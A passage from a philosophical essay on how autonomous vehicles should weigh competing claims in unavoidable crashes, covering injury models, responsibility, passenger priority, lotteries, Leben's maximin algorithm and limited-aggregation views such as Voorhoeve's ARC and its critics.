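- A vehicle's shape matters. The height of its bonnet affects which part of a pedestrian's body it strikes, and SUVs protect their own passengers but are more dangerous to people in other vehicles.
- The formula assumes that harm rises in a straight line with Δv, apart from the constant. Open databases do not record the impact speeds needed to fit a better curve.

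The method also produces one figure for each vehicle, so everyone inside has the same claim. But a passenger next to the point of impact may be in much more danger than one on the far side, and a method built on individual claims should reflect that difference.

### What later injury models change

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) makes the most useful improvement for comparing a pedestrian with a passenger. It uses American crash data to fit separate harm curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so the same change of velocity can mean different harm for each group. The curves also account for the angle and area of impact. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and follows the probability of an injury graded 3 or higher.

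Their curves are logistic, so harm rises slowly at low speeds, steeply in the middle and slowly again as severe injury becomes nearly certain. At the top of the curve, extra speed adds little to the measured harm even though it makes death more likely. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. This is understandable, but someone comparing claims may have to decide, because one option may risk killing someone and another may risk permanently disabling someone.

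Pickering and Burnham make the opposite choice, dividing severity into five grades with penalties of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. For a pedestrian, the lowest grade corresponds to an impact at 6.7 metres per second and the highest to one at 24.6. Harm as calculated in the street case only quadruples across the same range. The steep penalties are a choice about which crashes to avoid, since no data could show that one injury is 14,400 times worse than another. Pickering and Burnham also treat a pedestrian struck at 15.7 metres per second as roughly equivalent to a passenger whose car has used up its crumple zone, and every comparison between pedestrians and passengers depends on that equivalence.

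If the car must hit one of two pedestrians, these differences in shape hardly matter, because every curve gives the stronger claim to the pedestrian the car would hit faster. They matter when designers multiply harm by probability or add up the harms of several people. Five pedestrians each facing a harm of 36 add up to 180, far less than one facing 576, but if the curve were nearly straight, the same five could easily outweigh the one.

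Other work casts doubt on whether speed and mass are enough. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) includes seat belts and occupant characteristics in its estimate of collision costs. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, found that different factors predicted different levels of injury. Being stopped or parked predicted no injury, while travelling straight or turning mattered more for predicting minor injuries. The study also linked daylight with minor injury. A correlation like that may improve a forecast, but daylight doesn't strengthen anyone's claim. Designers need to choose factors that affect what happens to a person's body.

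Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that a single collision can be much worse for one party than for the other. When the front of one car strikes the driver's door of another, the people in the second car are usually hurt more, even if the cars weigh the same and so undergo the same change of velocity. The thresholds above reflect this difference, at 5.56 metres per second for the driver's side and 7.78 for the front. The constant of 1.11 does not, because it is the same for everyone above a threshold.

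### Responsibility for creating the danger

Even a perfect forecast of injuries might not be enough to determine how strong each person's claim is. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that it also matters who created the danger. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of Ricky's truck. She cannot stop, so she must either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer into Sven, even though that would put one life at risk instead of three.

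He contrasts this with three marathon runners who take a wrong turn because of misleading signs. They reasonably believe that the road is closed to traffic, and they too jump over a barrier in front of a vehicle. Here he thinks the driver should steer towards the one person on the footpath, because the runners, unlike the students, had no way of knowing that they were taking a risk. On his account, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they could have known that their action might create it, had a reasonable alternative, and acted voluntarily. Students fleeing a terrorist attack would have had no reasonable alternative, so they would keep their full protection.

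Kauppinen argues that the students are liable to the harm, meaning that directing it at them would not wrong them, but he does not say that they deserve it. He suggests a defence that Scanlon could accept. Someone who had a real opportunity to avoid a danger has a weaker objection to a principle that exposes her to it, while Sven can object strongly to bearing the consequences of other people's choices. This defence fits the competing-claims method well because each person's objection refers only to their own situation.

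However, a weaker objection still counts. Kauppinen proposes a presumption against shifting any risk from responsible people to people who are not responsible. Read strictly, it has the same flaw as Lawlor's rule, because it would forbid Ricky from breaking Sven's wrist to save three lives. Discounting the responsible person's claim works better. Suppose each student's claim to avoid death is worth 100, and recklessness halves it to 50. It is then weaker than Sven's claim not to be killed, at 100, but much stronger than his claim not to suffer a broken wrist, at 10. Geisslinger and colleagues use such a discount in the part of their algorithm that reduces total risk. They keep it below 100 per cent, because the algorithm would otherwise give no weight to the responsible person's risk.

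Working out who is responsible is harder. Geisslinger and colleagues propose calculating every place that a road user could reach while obeying traffic law. If a collision happens outside that area, the software may classify her as responsible. This test would treat the students and the marathon runners alike, since both groups jumped over a barrier into traffic, so it misses the distinction that Kauppinen thinks decisive. Geisslinger and colleagues cite his work and accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for her life, but reply that designers have to work with the limited information a car can obtain. They left responsibility out of their simulations because the simulated road users did not react to the car, so the simulations don't show how well the discount works.

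They also hope it would discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars, assuming they will stop. That could only work if pedestrians knew about the discount, and running into traffic is already dangerous enough to deter most people. The harm from a mistake is much clearer, because an innocent person would lose part of her protection. Kauppinen himself doubts that cars can make these judgements in the near future. He suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with other people are likely, although he expects this would cause more accidents overall. For pedestrians, it seems better to leave responsibility out of the calculation until software can tell the two groups of runners apart.

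### The passenger's claim on her own car

The passenger's responsibility is easier to establish, because she usually chose to travel by car. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained automated car that goes out of control. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take its user, Jerry, into a ravine. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to use a car knowing that cars sometimes endanger people, and Janey did nothing comparable. Kauppinen concludes that the car should direct the greater share of the risk at Jerry. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, the software could even choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering him and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

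Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin reject the idea that users are responsible in this way. On their view, Jerry did what every other user of an automated car does and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame, but somebody must still bear the harm from his choice to travel, and it is fairer for Jerry to bear it. This is persuasive for an adult who could easily have stayed at home, but it does not apply to a child in the back seat, who did not choose to travel, or to someone who needs the car to reach a hospital in time. Discounting every passenger's claim would weaken their claims too.

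Evans and colleagues think that being a passenger might strengthen a person's claim. She may see the car as acting on her behalf, and so expect it to give more weight to her and her family than to strangers, especially when their lives are at stake. They treat this as one consideration alongside everyone's welfare, so it doesn't permit the car to protect her no matter what happens to others. They also see a practical reason to count it, because if people refuse to use cars that might sacrifice them, society will lose whatever safety the cars would have brought.

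Many philosophers think people may morally give their own lives some priority. Kauppinen accepts that a human driver whose car is careering towards a sunbather may not have to steer into a ravine to save him. But he denies that the car's programmer, who has no special tie to either person, has the same permission. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the car acts for its passenger or for a neutral third party. The expectations that Evans and colleagues describe do not settle this, since Janey presumably expects cars not to favour their passengers over her. A manufacturer may owe its customers something extra, but it is hard to see why Janey should be harmed because of a contract she did not sign.

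Simulations suggest that passengers would lose fairly little safety in ordinary traffic if cars stopped favouring them. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 traffic scenarios with software that minimised the car's risk, other road users' risk or a balance of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, the balanced version raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only other road users' risk produced the highest total risk, because it put the car in so much danger. In 2,000 scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues also found that software designed to share risk fairly left the car's risk similar to that under software that minimised only the car's risk, while people outside the car faced considerably less risk.

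In both sets of simulations, the other road users followed fixed paths and could not respond to the car. The results also concern traffic in general, where a little extra caution by the car can help everyone else. In a dilemma situation, that option may not exist, and any priority for the passenger directly increases the risk to someone else. Designers who want to give the passenger priority should at least keep it separate from the estimate of injury, as Evans and colleagues do by putting it in the rule that settles conflicts between passengers and other road users. Janey could then see whether the car hit her because she faced the lesser injury or because Jerry was its passenger.

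## Putting the strongest claim first

Once each claim has a measured strength, the simplest way to decide is to compare the claims pairwise and satisfy the strongest, however many people are on the other side. One advantage for a machine is that it needs to estimate only the worst injury anyone in an oncoming vehicle would suffer, not the number of people inside, which a car often cannot tell. But the rule gives no answer when the strongest claims on both sides are equal, as they are when every option is certain to kill somebody.

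### One life against five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the number of people who could be saved makes no moral difference. In his case, as Lawlor describes it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs all of a life-saving drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, giving each of the six an even chance, and would do so even if hundreds of people needed the drug. *A New Taurek Problem* traces this to three beliefs: that there is no impersonal point of view from which the loss of five separate lives is bad, that nobody is obliged to save the five, and that a rescuer should show each person equal and positive respect. The five lives are separate in that no one person would lose all of them.

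One of Taurek's arguments, if sound, would undermine the view that the strongest claim should win. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets it out using two strangers, X, who will lose his life, and Y, who will lose an arm. The argument is that Y would be permitted to save his own arm rather than X's life, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do, so we are not obliged to save X's life rather than Y's arm. Even a very large difference between two claims would then not settle which one to satisfy. Parfit denied that we are in Y's position, since Y may favour the arm because it is his. Kauppinen distinguishes a driver from a car's programmer on similar grounds, and the programmer is plainly in our position rather than Y's. Rejecting this argument removes one reason for thinking that numbers don't count, but it does not show that they do.

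A proportional lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and saving the five. The rescuer draws one of the six names and saves that person. If the name belongs to one of the five, the rescuer also saves the other four, because the same action saves all five.

| Procedure | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |
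| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the two lotteries grows with the size of the larger group. With 500 people on one side and one on the other, a coin toss leads to 250.5 expected deaths. When n people face one, the proportional lottery leads to 2n/(n + 1) expected deaths, which is always below 2. Always saving the larger group leads to one death, so giving the one person a proportional chance adds less than one expected death.

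A follower of Taurek might complain that the five get a better chance only because there are more of them. The usual defence is that each person contributes the same one-sixth chance, and the five end up with a better chance because they can be saved together. Lawlor thinks we need not choose between counting numbers and giving equal chances. He thinks numbers matter, but that we don't always have to save more people. On this view, a rescuer could toss a coin between saving four people and saving five, for example, but not between saving one and saving five hundred.

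### Whether another person can break a tie

Frances Kamm and Scanlon both argued that a rescuer can be required to save the five without adding up anyone's claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Ben, but not both. Their claims are equal, so he may toss a coin. Now suppose Carla is next to Ben, and the rescuer can save them both. If he still tosses a coin, Carla can object that her life has made no difference to his decision. Ben's claim already balances Ann's, so Carla's breaks the tie. Carla objects on her own behalf, and her objection does not depend on two deaths being a greater loss than one. Scanlon added that once everyone has counted in this way, there is no further reason to hold a lottery.

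Michael Otsuka objected that this allows aggregation. Carla's claim alone would tie with Ann's. It tips the decision only because Ben's claim is on the same side, so Ann loses to the two claims together. Pairwise comparison doesn't allow claims to be combined. The only pairs to compare are Ann with Ben and Ann with Carla, and both are ties.

Defenders of Scanlon reply that Carla is complaining about how the rule treats her, and that his theory allows this kind of complaint, as it does from someone who loses under a racial rule. But tossing a coin does take some account of Carla, since it gives her the same chance as Ann. Someone sympathetic to Taurek can also deny that equal claims cancel out like weights on a scale. A person torn between two careers, for example, may still be torn after one offers slightly more money.

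Another reply concedes the point and says that adding equal claims is harmless. This seems more honest, but it needs a limit. Kamm considered a case in which we can either save Ann or both save Ben and cure a third person's sore throat. She thought the sore throat should not deprive Ann of her chance of being saved. A designer who lets extra claims break ties therefore has to say how large they must be, which comes close to accepting limited aggregation.

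### What a lottery would require of a machine

A designer who prefers a lottery has to build one into the car. Ordinary software calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knows that value can predict them. The draw should come from a physical source, such as electrical noise in a dedicated chip, so that neither the owner nor the manufacturer can predict or influence the result.

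The software must also draw lots only once in each emergency. Leben's *Ethics for Robots* (2019) describes an automated wheelchair that revises its path up to five times a second. Suppose a car tossed a coin at every revision and swerved irreversibly the first time the toss came up for swerving. After five tosses, the chance that it had swerved would be 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent after a single toss.

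Investigators would need a tamper-proof record of the options, the people detected, the odds and the result. Without one, they could not tell a fair draw from a fault or a hidden preference. Even with one, a single result proves little, because a fair lottery can produce any result, so they would have to test the chip separately or compare many crashes. They would also need to check the count of people, since a car that overlooked two of the five would set the odds at 1/4 and 3/4. A coin toss does not depend on the count, which is a modest practical point in Taurek's favour.

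### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben wanted a rule definite enough to program. He took it from John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. Rawls thought they would choose by maximin, picking the option whose worst-off person fares best.

Leben first applied this to cars in a 2017 paper. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) illustrates his method with a car that has one passenger and four pedestrians in its path. It can slow down, which would still hit the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall. Anyone it does not hit or crash has a 99 per cent chance of survival. The software proceeds as follows:

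1. It estimates every person's probability of survival under each action, using records of similar crashes. Slowing down leaves each pedestrian with 0.05, and swerving leaves the passenger with 0.01.
2. It finds the lowest probability under each action, which gives 0.05 for slowing down and 0.01 for swerving.
3. It selects the action with the higher of these two figures, so the car slows down and hits the pedestrians.
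4. If the lowest figures are tied, it sets them aside and compares the next lowest, continuing until one action wins. If no figures are left, it chooses at random.

Slowing down gives 1.19 expected survivors, against 3.97 for swerving. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected numbers of survivors would hardly change. Leben replies to people who find this counterintuitive that any moral rule will sometimes give such results if a machine follows it consistently. He also thinks that people who really did not know which position they would occupy might favour maximin.

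His book changes how ties are handled. The earlier version, which he calls Maximin+, set aside every tied figure at once. When one person and five others face equally certain death, this removes all the deaths from both sides, leaving only equally healthy survivors, so the car chooses at random. The later version, Leximin, removes one tied figure from each side at a time. After the first removal, four deaths remain on one side and none on the other, so the car saves the five.

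Leben changed his mind because Maximin+, unlike Leximin, can fail to prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. For example, if three people could receive either (1, 2, 2) or (1, 1, 2) units of some good, Maximin+ ranks the options equally, although the first is better for the second person and the same for the others. Leben also mentions Scanlon's thought that a person whose fate is lumped in with other people's can complain that her life is being unfairly discounted, so he has in effect accepted the tie-breaking argument.

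But Leximin lets a minor harm, such as a sore throat, decide who is saved when the strongest claims are tied. Suppose a car must leave either its passenger or a pedestrian with a 5 per cent chance of survival and the other with 99 per cent, and that sparing the passenger would also lower a nearby cyclist's chance from 99 per cent to 98. The worst-off person has a 5 per cent chance either way, so Leximin spares the pedestrian because of the cyclist's one percentage point, instead of holding a lottery between the passenger and the pedestrian.

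Leben's book also measures each person's change from their present state rather than their final position. In one example, Ethan starts with 12 units of primary goods (Rawls's term for things everyone wants, such as health and opportunity) and Sean starts with 34. One action would leave Ethan with 33 and Sean with 48, and another would leave Ethan with 28 and Sean with 59. The first is better for Ethan, who is worse off than Sean throughout. But the smallest gain is 14 under the first action and 16 under the second, so Leben's rule picks the second. (The book gives Ethan's gain of 16 as 14, but this error does not change the result.) As with the vehicle models that measure only losses, measuring change matters mainly in hospitals, where it could disadvantage the patient who was already most ill.

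For ordinary driving, Leben suggests scoring every path by the risk to whoever would fare worst on it and steering away from paths with high scores. If a path carries a risk of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for a cyclist, he would score it 80. A utilitarian would score it 90, and a car that protected only its passenger would score it 10. He predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions overall and that his might have fewer fatal ones, but he reports no simulation to test this. The score leaves out everyone except the worst-off person, so it would not break ties the way Leximin does.

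Since the rule protects whoever is most vulnerable, a car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet. Leben rightly dismisses the worry that riders would leave their helmets at home, because such dilemmas are extremely rare and helmets help in ordinary crashes. He is less convincing when he argues that the rule is not unfair to careful riders because the software is designed to raise the lowest chance of survival, not to target anybody. The rider with the helmet can accept that nobody meant to target her and still object to being hit because she took a precaution.

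### One percentage point against ninety

The rule is weakest when the worst-off person has almost nothing at stake. In a hypothetical case, one person is in grave danger whatever the car does, and five others are in grave danger only if it takes the first option.

| Option | The one's chance of survival | Each of the five's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 0.27 |
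| 2 | 1% | 95% | 4.76 |

Maximin selects option 1 because 2 per cent is higher than 1 per cent. Leximin gives the same result, since there is no tie to break. Each of the five loses 90 percentage points so that one person can gain one, and adding more people to the five would not change the choice.

Keeling (2017) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that we should reject Leben's answer. Nyholm summarises two of Keeling's objections. The first is that Leben misinterprets how Rawls would reason about crashes. For instance, survival is a primary good, but it is not obvious that a probability of survival is one. The second is that even someone behind the veil would not be rational to choose by maximin. If she were equally likely to be any of the six people in the table, she would have a 4.5 per cent chance of surviving under option 1 and a 79 per cent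 chance under option 2.

Standard decision theory supports this second objection because it assumes that a small enough chance of the worst outcome can be worth accepting for a large enough chance of something better. Someone who judges every gamble by its worst possible result can never make that trade.

Leben replies that the veil should be thick, hiding how many people occupy each position as well as who they are. The badly placed group might contain five people or five million, so nobody behind the veil can calculate her odds. This rules out the figures of 4.5 and 79 per cent, but it does not make option 1 attractive. She would still know that one position gains a single point and another loses 90, and only extreme caution would make her choose the single point. A thick veil also fits badly with Leximin, because breaking ties under Leximin requires knowing how many people share a bad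 outcome. Leben allows numbers to matter when the losses are equal, but that looks like an exception added to get the right result.

He also argues that maximin leads self-interested people to cooperate in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where utilitarian rules can fail. However, the people in a crash are not choosing whether to cooperate. Nyholm rejects the starting point altogether. He thinks that after a crash, people will want a moral value or principle that directly justifies what the car did, rather than an account of what self-interested people would have chosen.

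A designer who cares about claims has a simpler objection to maximin. If the strength of a claim is what someone stands to lose between the two options, the one person's claim is 1 point and each of the other five has a claim of 90. Any one of the five therefore has a stronger claim than the one person, which favours option 2 without adding claims together. Maximin instead chooses option 1 because it protects the person who would end up worst off. Measuring each loss from being unhurt also favours option 1, because the one person's shortfall from 99 per cent is 97 points under option 1 and 98 under option 2.

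Comparing the gaps between options has its own problem, which appears once there are three of them. Suppose three people have these chances of survival:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 20% |

Between A and B, Ann's claim to 30 extra points is the strongest, so B wins. Between B and C, Ben's claim to 30 points is the strongest, so C wins. Between C and A, Carla's claim to 30 points is the strongest, so A wins. Every option loses to another, so the software would have no stable choice. Maximin picks A and avoids such cycles, which is an advantage for a machine that may have dozens of paths to rank.

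Rounding the chances would not reliably prevent maximin's worst results. If the software rounded each chance to the nearest 5 per cent, the 2 and the 1 in the test case would both become 0. Under leximin, the car would then break the tie by comparing 5 with 95, and pick option 2. But if the one person's chances were 3 and 2 per cent, they would round to 5 and 0, and the car would pick option 1 again, leaving each of the other five with a chance 90 percentage points lower than under option 2.

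## Letting many weaker claims outweigh a stronger one

Limited aggregation is the middle way between always satisfying the strongest claim and adding up every claim. The best-known version is Voorhoeve's Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. A decision-maker who follows it takes these steps:

1. She identifies everyone whose well-being depends on the choice and works out which of their claims compete.
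2. She scores each claim by how much the person would gain from help and how badly off that person would be without it.
3. She compares each claim with the strongest claim competing against it and discards it if it is too weak by comparison. Voorhoeve calls the remaining claims relevant.
4. She adds up the relevant claims that each option would satisfy and chooses the option with the highest total.

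Suppose a rescue boat has time to reach only one of three places. The claim strengths below are invented. A claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim against it.

| Option | People the boat would save | Strength of each claim | Sum of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 facing death | 100 | 100 |
| B | 4 facing serious injury | 30 | 120 |
| C | 20 facing minor injury | 8 | 160 |

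In a choice between A and B, each serious injury counts because 30 is more than a quarter of 100, so B wins by 120 to 100. In a choice between A and C, minor injuries do not count because 8 is less than 25, so A wins by 100 to 0 and would still win if a million people faced minor injuries.

### Sympathy and self-concern

It may seem odd that a minor injury counts for nothing against a death, rather than for very little. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, explains this by distinguishing reasons that are outweighed from reasons that don't apply. A person's headache is a reason to help her rather than save someone else's finger, even if the finger matters more. But it is no reason to help her rather than save someone's life.

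Voorhoeve's rationale starts from what people may do for themselves. He thinks someone may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, even though death is worse than losing a leg, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a mild migraine. A decision-maker can therefore imagine being each person in turn and ask whether that person could permissibly put her own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. If so, the decision-maker can sympathise with her wish to come first, and counts her claim. Otherwise, the decision-maker excludes it out of respect for the person with the most at stake.

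On this account, a cut-off of a quarter means that each person may weigh her own loss up to four times as heavily as a stranger's. Someone facing serious injury could then value her claim at up to 120, which outweighs a death. Someone facing minor injury could value hers at up to 32, which outweighs a serious injury but not a death.

Frances Kamm and Victor Tadros doubt that the two questions are connected this way. They think a person may keep her own finger rather than save a stranger's life, even though no number of other people's fingers outweighs a life. Tadros concludes that relevance is morally basic and needs no deeper explanation.

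Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, tested the connection against ordinary people's judgements. They asked 138 people whether a hospital should use extra money to treat many severed fingers or to save one patient with a head injury. About 66 per cent chose the patient, however many fingers the hospital could save. Everyone then said how much harm they would be obliged to accept to rescue somebody from a burning building. On Voorhoeve's account, people who think fingers are irrelevant to a life should also think that a rescuer must be willing to lose one. Yet 41 per cent of those who chose the patient said they would not be obliged to lose a finger, and the two sets of answers were only weakly related. Kneer and Viehoff accept that this cannot refute Voorhoeve, whose argument concerns what people are really permitted to do. But the results suggest that designers could not find the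 public's cut-off by asking people what they would sacrifice.

A small difference in score near the cut-off can reverse the decision. In a choice between B and C, a minor injury must score at least 7.5 to count. If it scores 8, the twenty minor injuries outweigh the competing claims by 160 to 120, but if it scores 7, they are outweighed by 120 to 0. No existing measure of crash injuries is precise enough to justify such a sudden change. Alec Walen proposes that a claim lose weight gradually as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens, until it has none. That would remove the jump, but a designer would still have to decide how quickly the weight should fall.

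### Three options that defeat one another

The example now contains a cycle. B beats A by 120 to 100, C beats B by 160 to 120, and A beats C by 100 to 0. If a planner compares two options, eliminates the loser and compares the winner with the remaining option, the result depends on which two she compares first.

| Opening comparison | Winner | Next comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B and C | C |
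| B and C | C | C and A | A |
| A and C | A | A and B | B |

The option that enters last always wins. If the software took the options in alphabetical order, it would send the boat to the twenty people with minor injuries and leave someone to die, which ARC is supposed to prevent. Nobody could justify that to the dying person's family by citing the order of the options.

Voorhoeve avoids this by comparing all the options at once. Each minor injury now competes with a death as well as with serious injuries, so the minor injuries don't count. The serious injuries still count, and B wins with 120, against 100 for A and 0 for C.

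This solution has an odd consequence, which Alastair Norcross pointed out in a similar case. Suppose the boat is heading for B when a wreck blocks the route to A. The minor injuries now compete only with serious injuries, so they count again, and the boat should turn towards C. The planner has changed her mind because she lost an option she was not going to take. This violates contraction consistency, a common principle of rational choice, which requires the best option in a set to remain best when other options disappear.

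Voorhoeve and Kamm defend the switch by appealing to respect. While the boat could still save the dying person, it would be disrespectful to leave her to help people with minor injuries, but not to help people with serious ones. Once nobody can save her, that objection to C no longer applies. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) finds this reply convincing, though he is otherwise a critic of the view. He points out that even a utilitarian can choose in cycles. Suppose a prize could go to Dana, Eli or Fay. Everyone else prefers Dana to Eli and Eli to Fay, but losing to Dana would make Fay so miserable that her misery outweighs their preference. A utilitarian choosing between two people at a time would pick Dana over Eli, Eli over Fay, and Fay over Dana.

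A utilitarian could deny that this is a real cycle, because giving Dana the prize and upsetting Fay is a different option from giving Dana the prize ahead of Eli. Voorhoeve similarly says of rescues that going to C and leaving somebody to die is a different option from going to C when nobody is dying.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this does not solve the problems caused by a cyclic pattern of choice. She draws on the money pump, an argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Someone about to choose A might pay a small fee to switch to B, another to switch to C and a third to return to A, paying three times to end up where she started. Privitera argues that if morality requires people to bear moderate burdens to do the right thing, ARC would sometimes require them to bear unnecessary ones. Critics of money pumps usually reply that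 a person who foresaw this would refuse the first trade, although Wlodek Rabinowicz has argued that foresight does not always protect her.

A planner who considers all three options together avoids this trap, because she goes to B and stays with it. But options open and close during an emergency. If the wreck drifted across the route to A and away again, the boat would turn from B to C and back to B, and might reach nobody in time. Software that revises its plans several times a second would need to account for the time lost in each change of course.

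Mann agrees that B seems the right choice in a case like this, but she rejects Voorhoeve's way of reaching it, arguing that testing each claim against the whole set of options gives the wrong answer in other cases. On her account, a claim is only a reason to choose one option over another particular option. The paired comparisons don't settle the choice between A, B and C, since each wins once and loses once. The margins don't lead to B either, because B loses by 40 and A by only 20, so a planner who wanted the narrowest defeat would choose A. Mann therefore proposes a rule that still weighs options in pairs but depends on more than which option wins each comparison.

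### Equal additions that change the result

Tomlin's own objection needs only two options. Suppose B beats A by 120 to 100, and the planner then learns that five more people face minor injuries at each place. The additions are identical, so they should make no difference. But the five at A count, because their claims compete with serious injuries at B, and a minor injury's weight of 8 is more than a quarter of a serious injury's 30. The five at B don't count, because their claims compete with a death at A, and 8 is less than a quarter of 100. A now wins by 140 to 120.

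Even if five people faced minor injuries at A and a billion faced them at B, the result would still be 140 to 120. Tomlin thinks that equal claims should have equal weight, and this reading of ARC breaks that principle. The appeal to respect does not help here, because the planner was already willing to leave the dying person to save the four with serious injuries. It is hard to see how also saving other people could make leaving her disrespectful.

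Voorhoeve limited his discussion to cases where the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant, so his examples did not raise this problem. A designer of vehicle software cannot impose the same limit, because a single crash can easily kill one passenger and bruise another.

ARC can also be read as requiring the planner to compare every claim with the strongest one in the case, even if both are on the same side. All ten minor injuries are then irrelevant, and B keeps its lead of 120 to 100. But suppose, in an example adapted from Tomlin, that a lifeboat is heading for the twenty people at C instead of the four at B, because C's claims total 160 and B's total 120. The crew then learns that someone at C is dying. The dying person's claim makes the twenty minor injuries irrelevant, so C's total falls to 100 and the crew must turn around and go to B. Learning that a group includes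 a dying person should not make it less important to rescue that group.

Tomlin also tests rules that combine the two readings. One counts a claim if it is relevant to the strongest claim against it, or if it is at least as strong as some other claim that counts. This rule solves both of the problems above but creates another in A against C, where the boat should save the dying person. If a person with a minor injury is added to A, that injury counts because it competes only with other minor injuries. The twenty injuries at C are just as strong, so they count too, and A now loses by 108 to 160. Tomlin suspects that no rule of this kind can both treat equal claims equally and ensure that adding a claim never harms the group that gains it.

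### Repairs

In *The relevance view*, Mann defends ARC against Tomlin and keeps the test against the strongest claim on the other side. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, describe her strategy as denying that principles of decision theory, such as the principle that equal additions cancel out, apply to these cases. For the boat, this means accepting the result of 140 to 120 and going to A. There is some reason for this, since the two groups of five face different competing claims, but the five at B could still object that their injuries are just as bad. Mann (2026) develops and defends the view further in a doctoral thesis that starts from Voorhoeve's version.

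Other philosophers have changed the procedure. Tadros proposed that a claim too weak to count against a death may still count against something else in the same case. Van Gils, working partly with Tomlin, developed this idea into a more precise procedure called sequential claims-matching. The planner cancels the strongest claim against relevant claims on the other side, then does the same with the strongest claim left, until only one side has claims remaining.

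With five minor injuries on each side, the death at A cancels 100 of the 120 points of serious injury at B, leaving 20. Each side's minor injuries are worth 40 points. Those at A cancel the remaining 20 points at B and have 20 left. The minor injuries at B then cancel that 20, so B wins by 20, the same margin as before the additions. Matching also still sends the lifeboat to C, because the death there cancels 100 points of serious injury and the twenty minor injuries easily outweigh the other 20.

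Van Gils finds the method ambiguous about how to match claims and how to treat what remains of a partly cancelled claim. The remainder can decide whether someone lives. Suppose one person faces death, while three others face serious injury and two face minor injury. The serious injuries cancel 90 of the 100 points for the first person's claim, leaving 10. If those 10 points are still part of a claim to life, the minor injuries are irrelevant and the person facing death is saved. If they form a new claim worth 10, the minor injuries count and outweigh it by 16 to 10. It seems better to treat the remainder as part of a claim to life, because otherwise two minor injuries would settle whether someone dies.

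Matching, like Leximin, also lets a trivial benefit break a tie between two deaths. Kneer and Viehoff tested this with 109 people, using a story in which a rescuer had one dose of antidote for two women with fatal snake bites. One woman's husband had a headache that would pass in half an hour, and the rescuer could cure it only if she went to that couple. Matching would always send her there, but 55 per cent said she should toss a coin between the women. In another version, the husband would have a mild headache about once a week from then on unless she treated him. Only 22 per cent then chose the coin, and 67 per cent saved his wife. Kneer and Viehoff treat the coin-tossers as evidence against matching. But the weekly headaches are also hard to reconcile with ARC, because they are probably too weak to be relevant to a death, and most people still let them break the tie.

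Liao and Lim propose deciding which claims count by a fixed threshold, rather than by comparing claims with one another. The threshold is based on what human beings need to pursue a good life, such as being able to think, move about and form relationships. Claims above it can be added together against any other claim. Claims below it, such as those to avoid liver spots or hangovers, never count against a claim above it. If the boat's serious injuries are above the threshold and its minor ones below, B comes first, A second and C last. This ranking has no cycle, and blocking the route to A does not change the order of B and C.

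The table shows how each approach handles Tomlin's cases. The matching row assumes that leftovers carry over at full value.

| Approach | A against B | Five minor injuries added to each side | C against B | One death added to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test against strongest claim on the other side | B, 120 to 100 | A, 140 to 120 | C, 160 to 120 | C, 260 to 120 |
| Test against strongest claim anywhere | B, 120 to 100 | B, 120 to 100 | C, 160 to 120 | B, 120 to 100 |
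| Sequential matching | B by 20 | B by 20 | C by 40 | C by 140 |
| Fixed threshold between minor and serious injury | B, 120 to 100 | B, 120 to 100 | B, 120 to 0 | B, 120 to 100 |

Matching gives the most plausible results in these four columns, but it does not remove the cycle between A, B and C. The fixed threshold removes the cycle by reversing the result of C against B. One serious injury then outweighs any number of minor ones, even though the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between a minor injury and a death.

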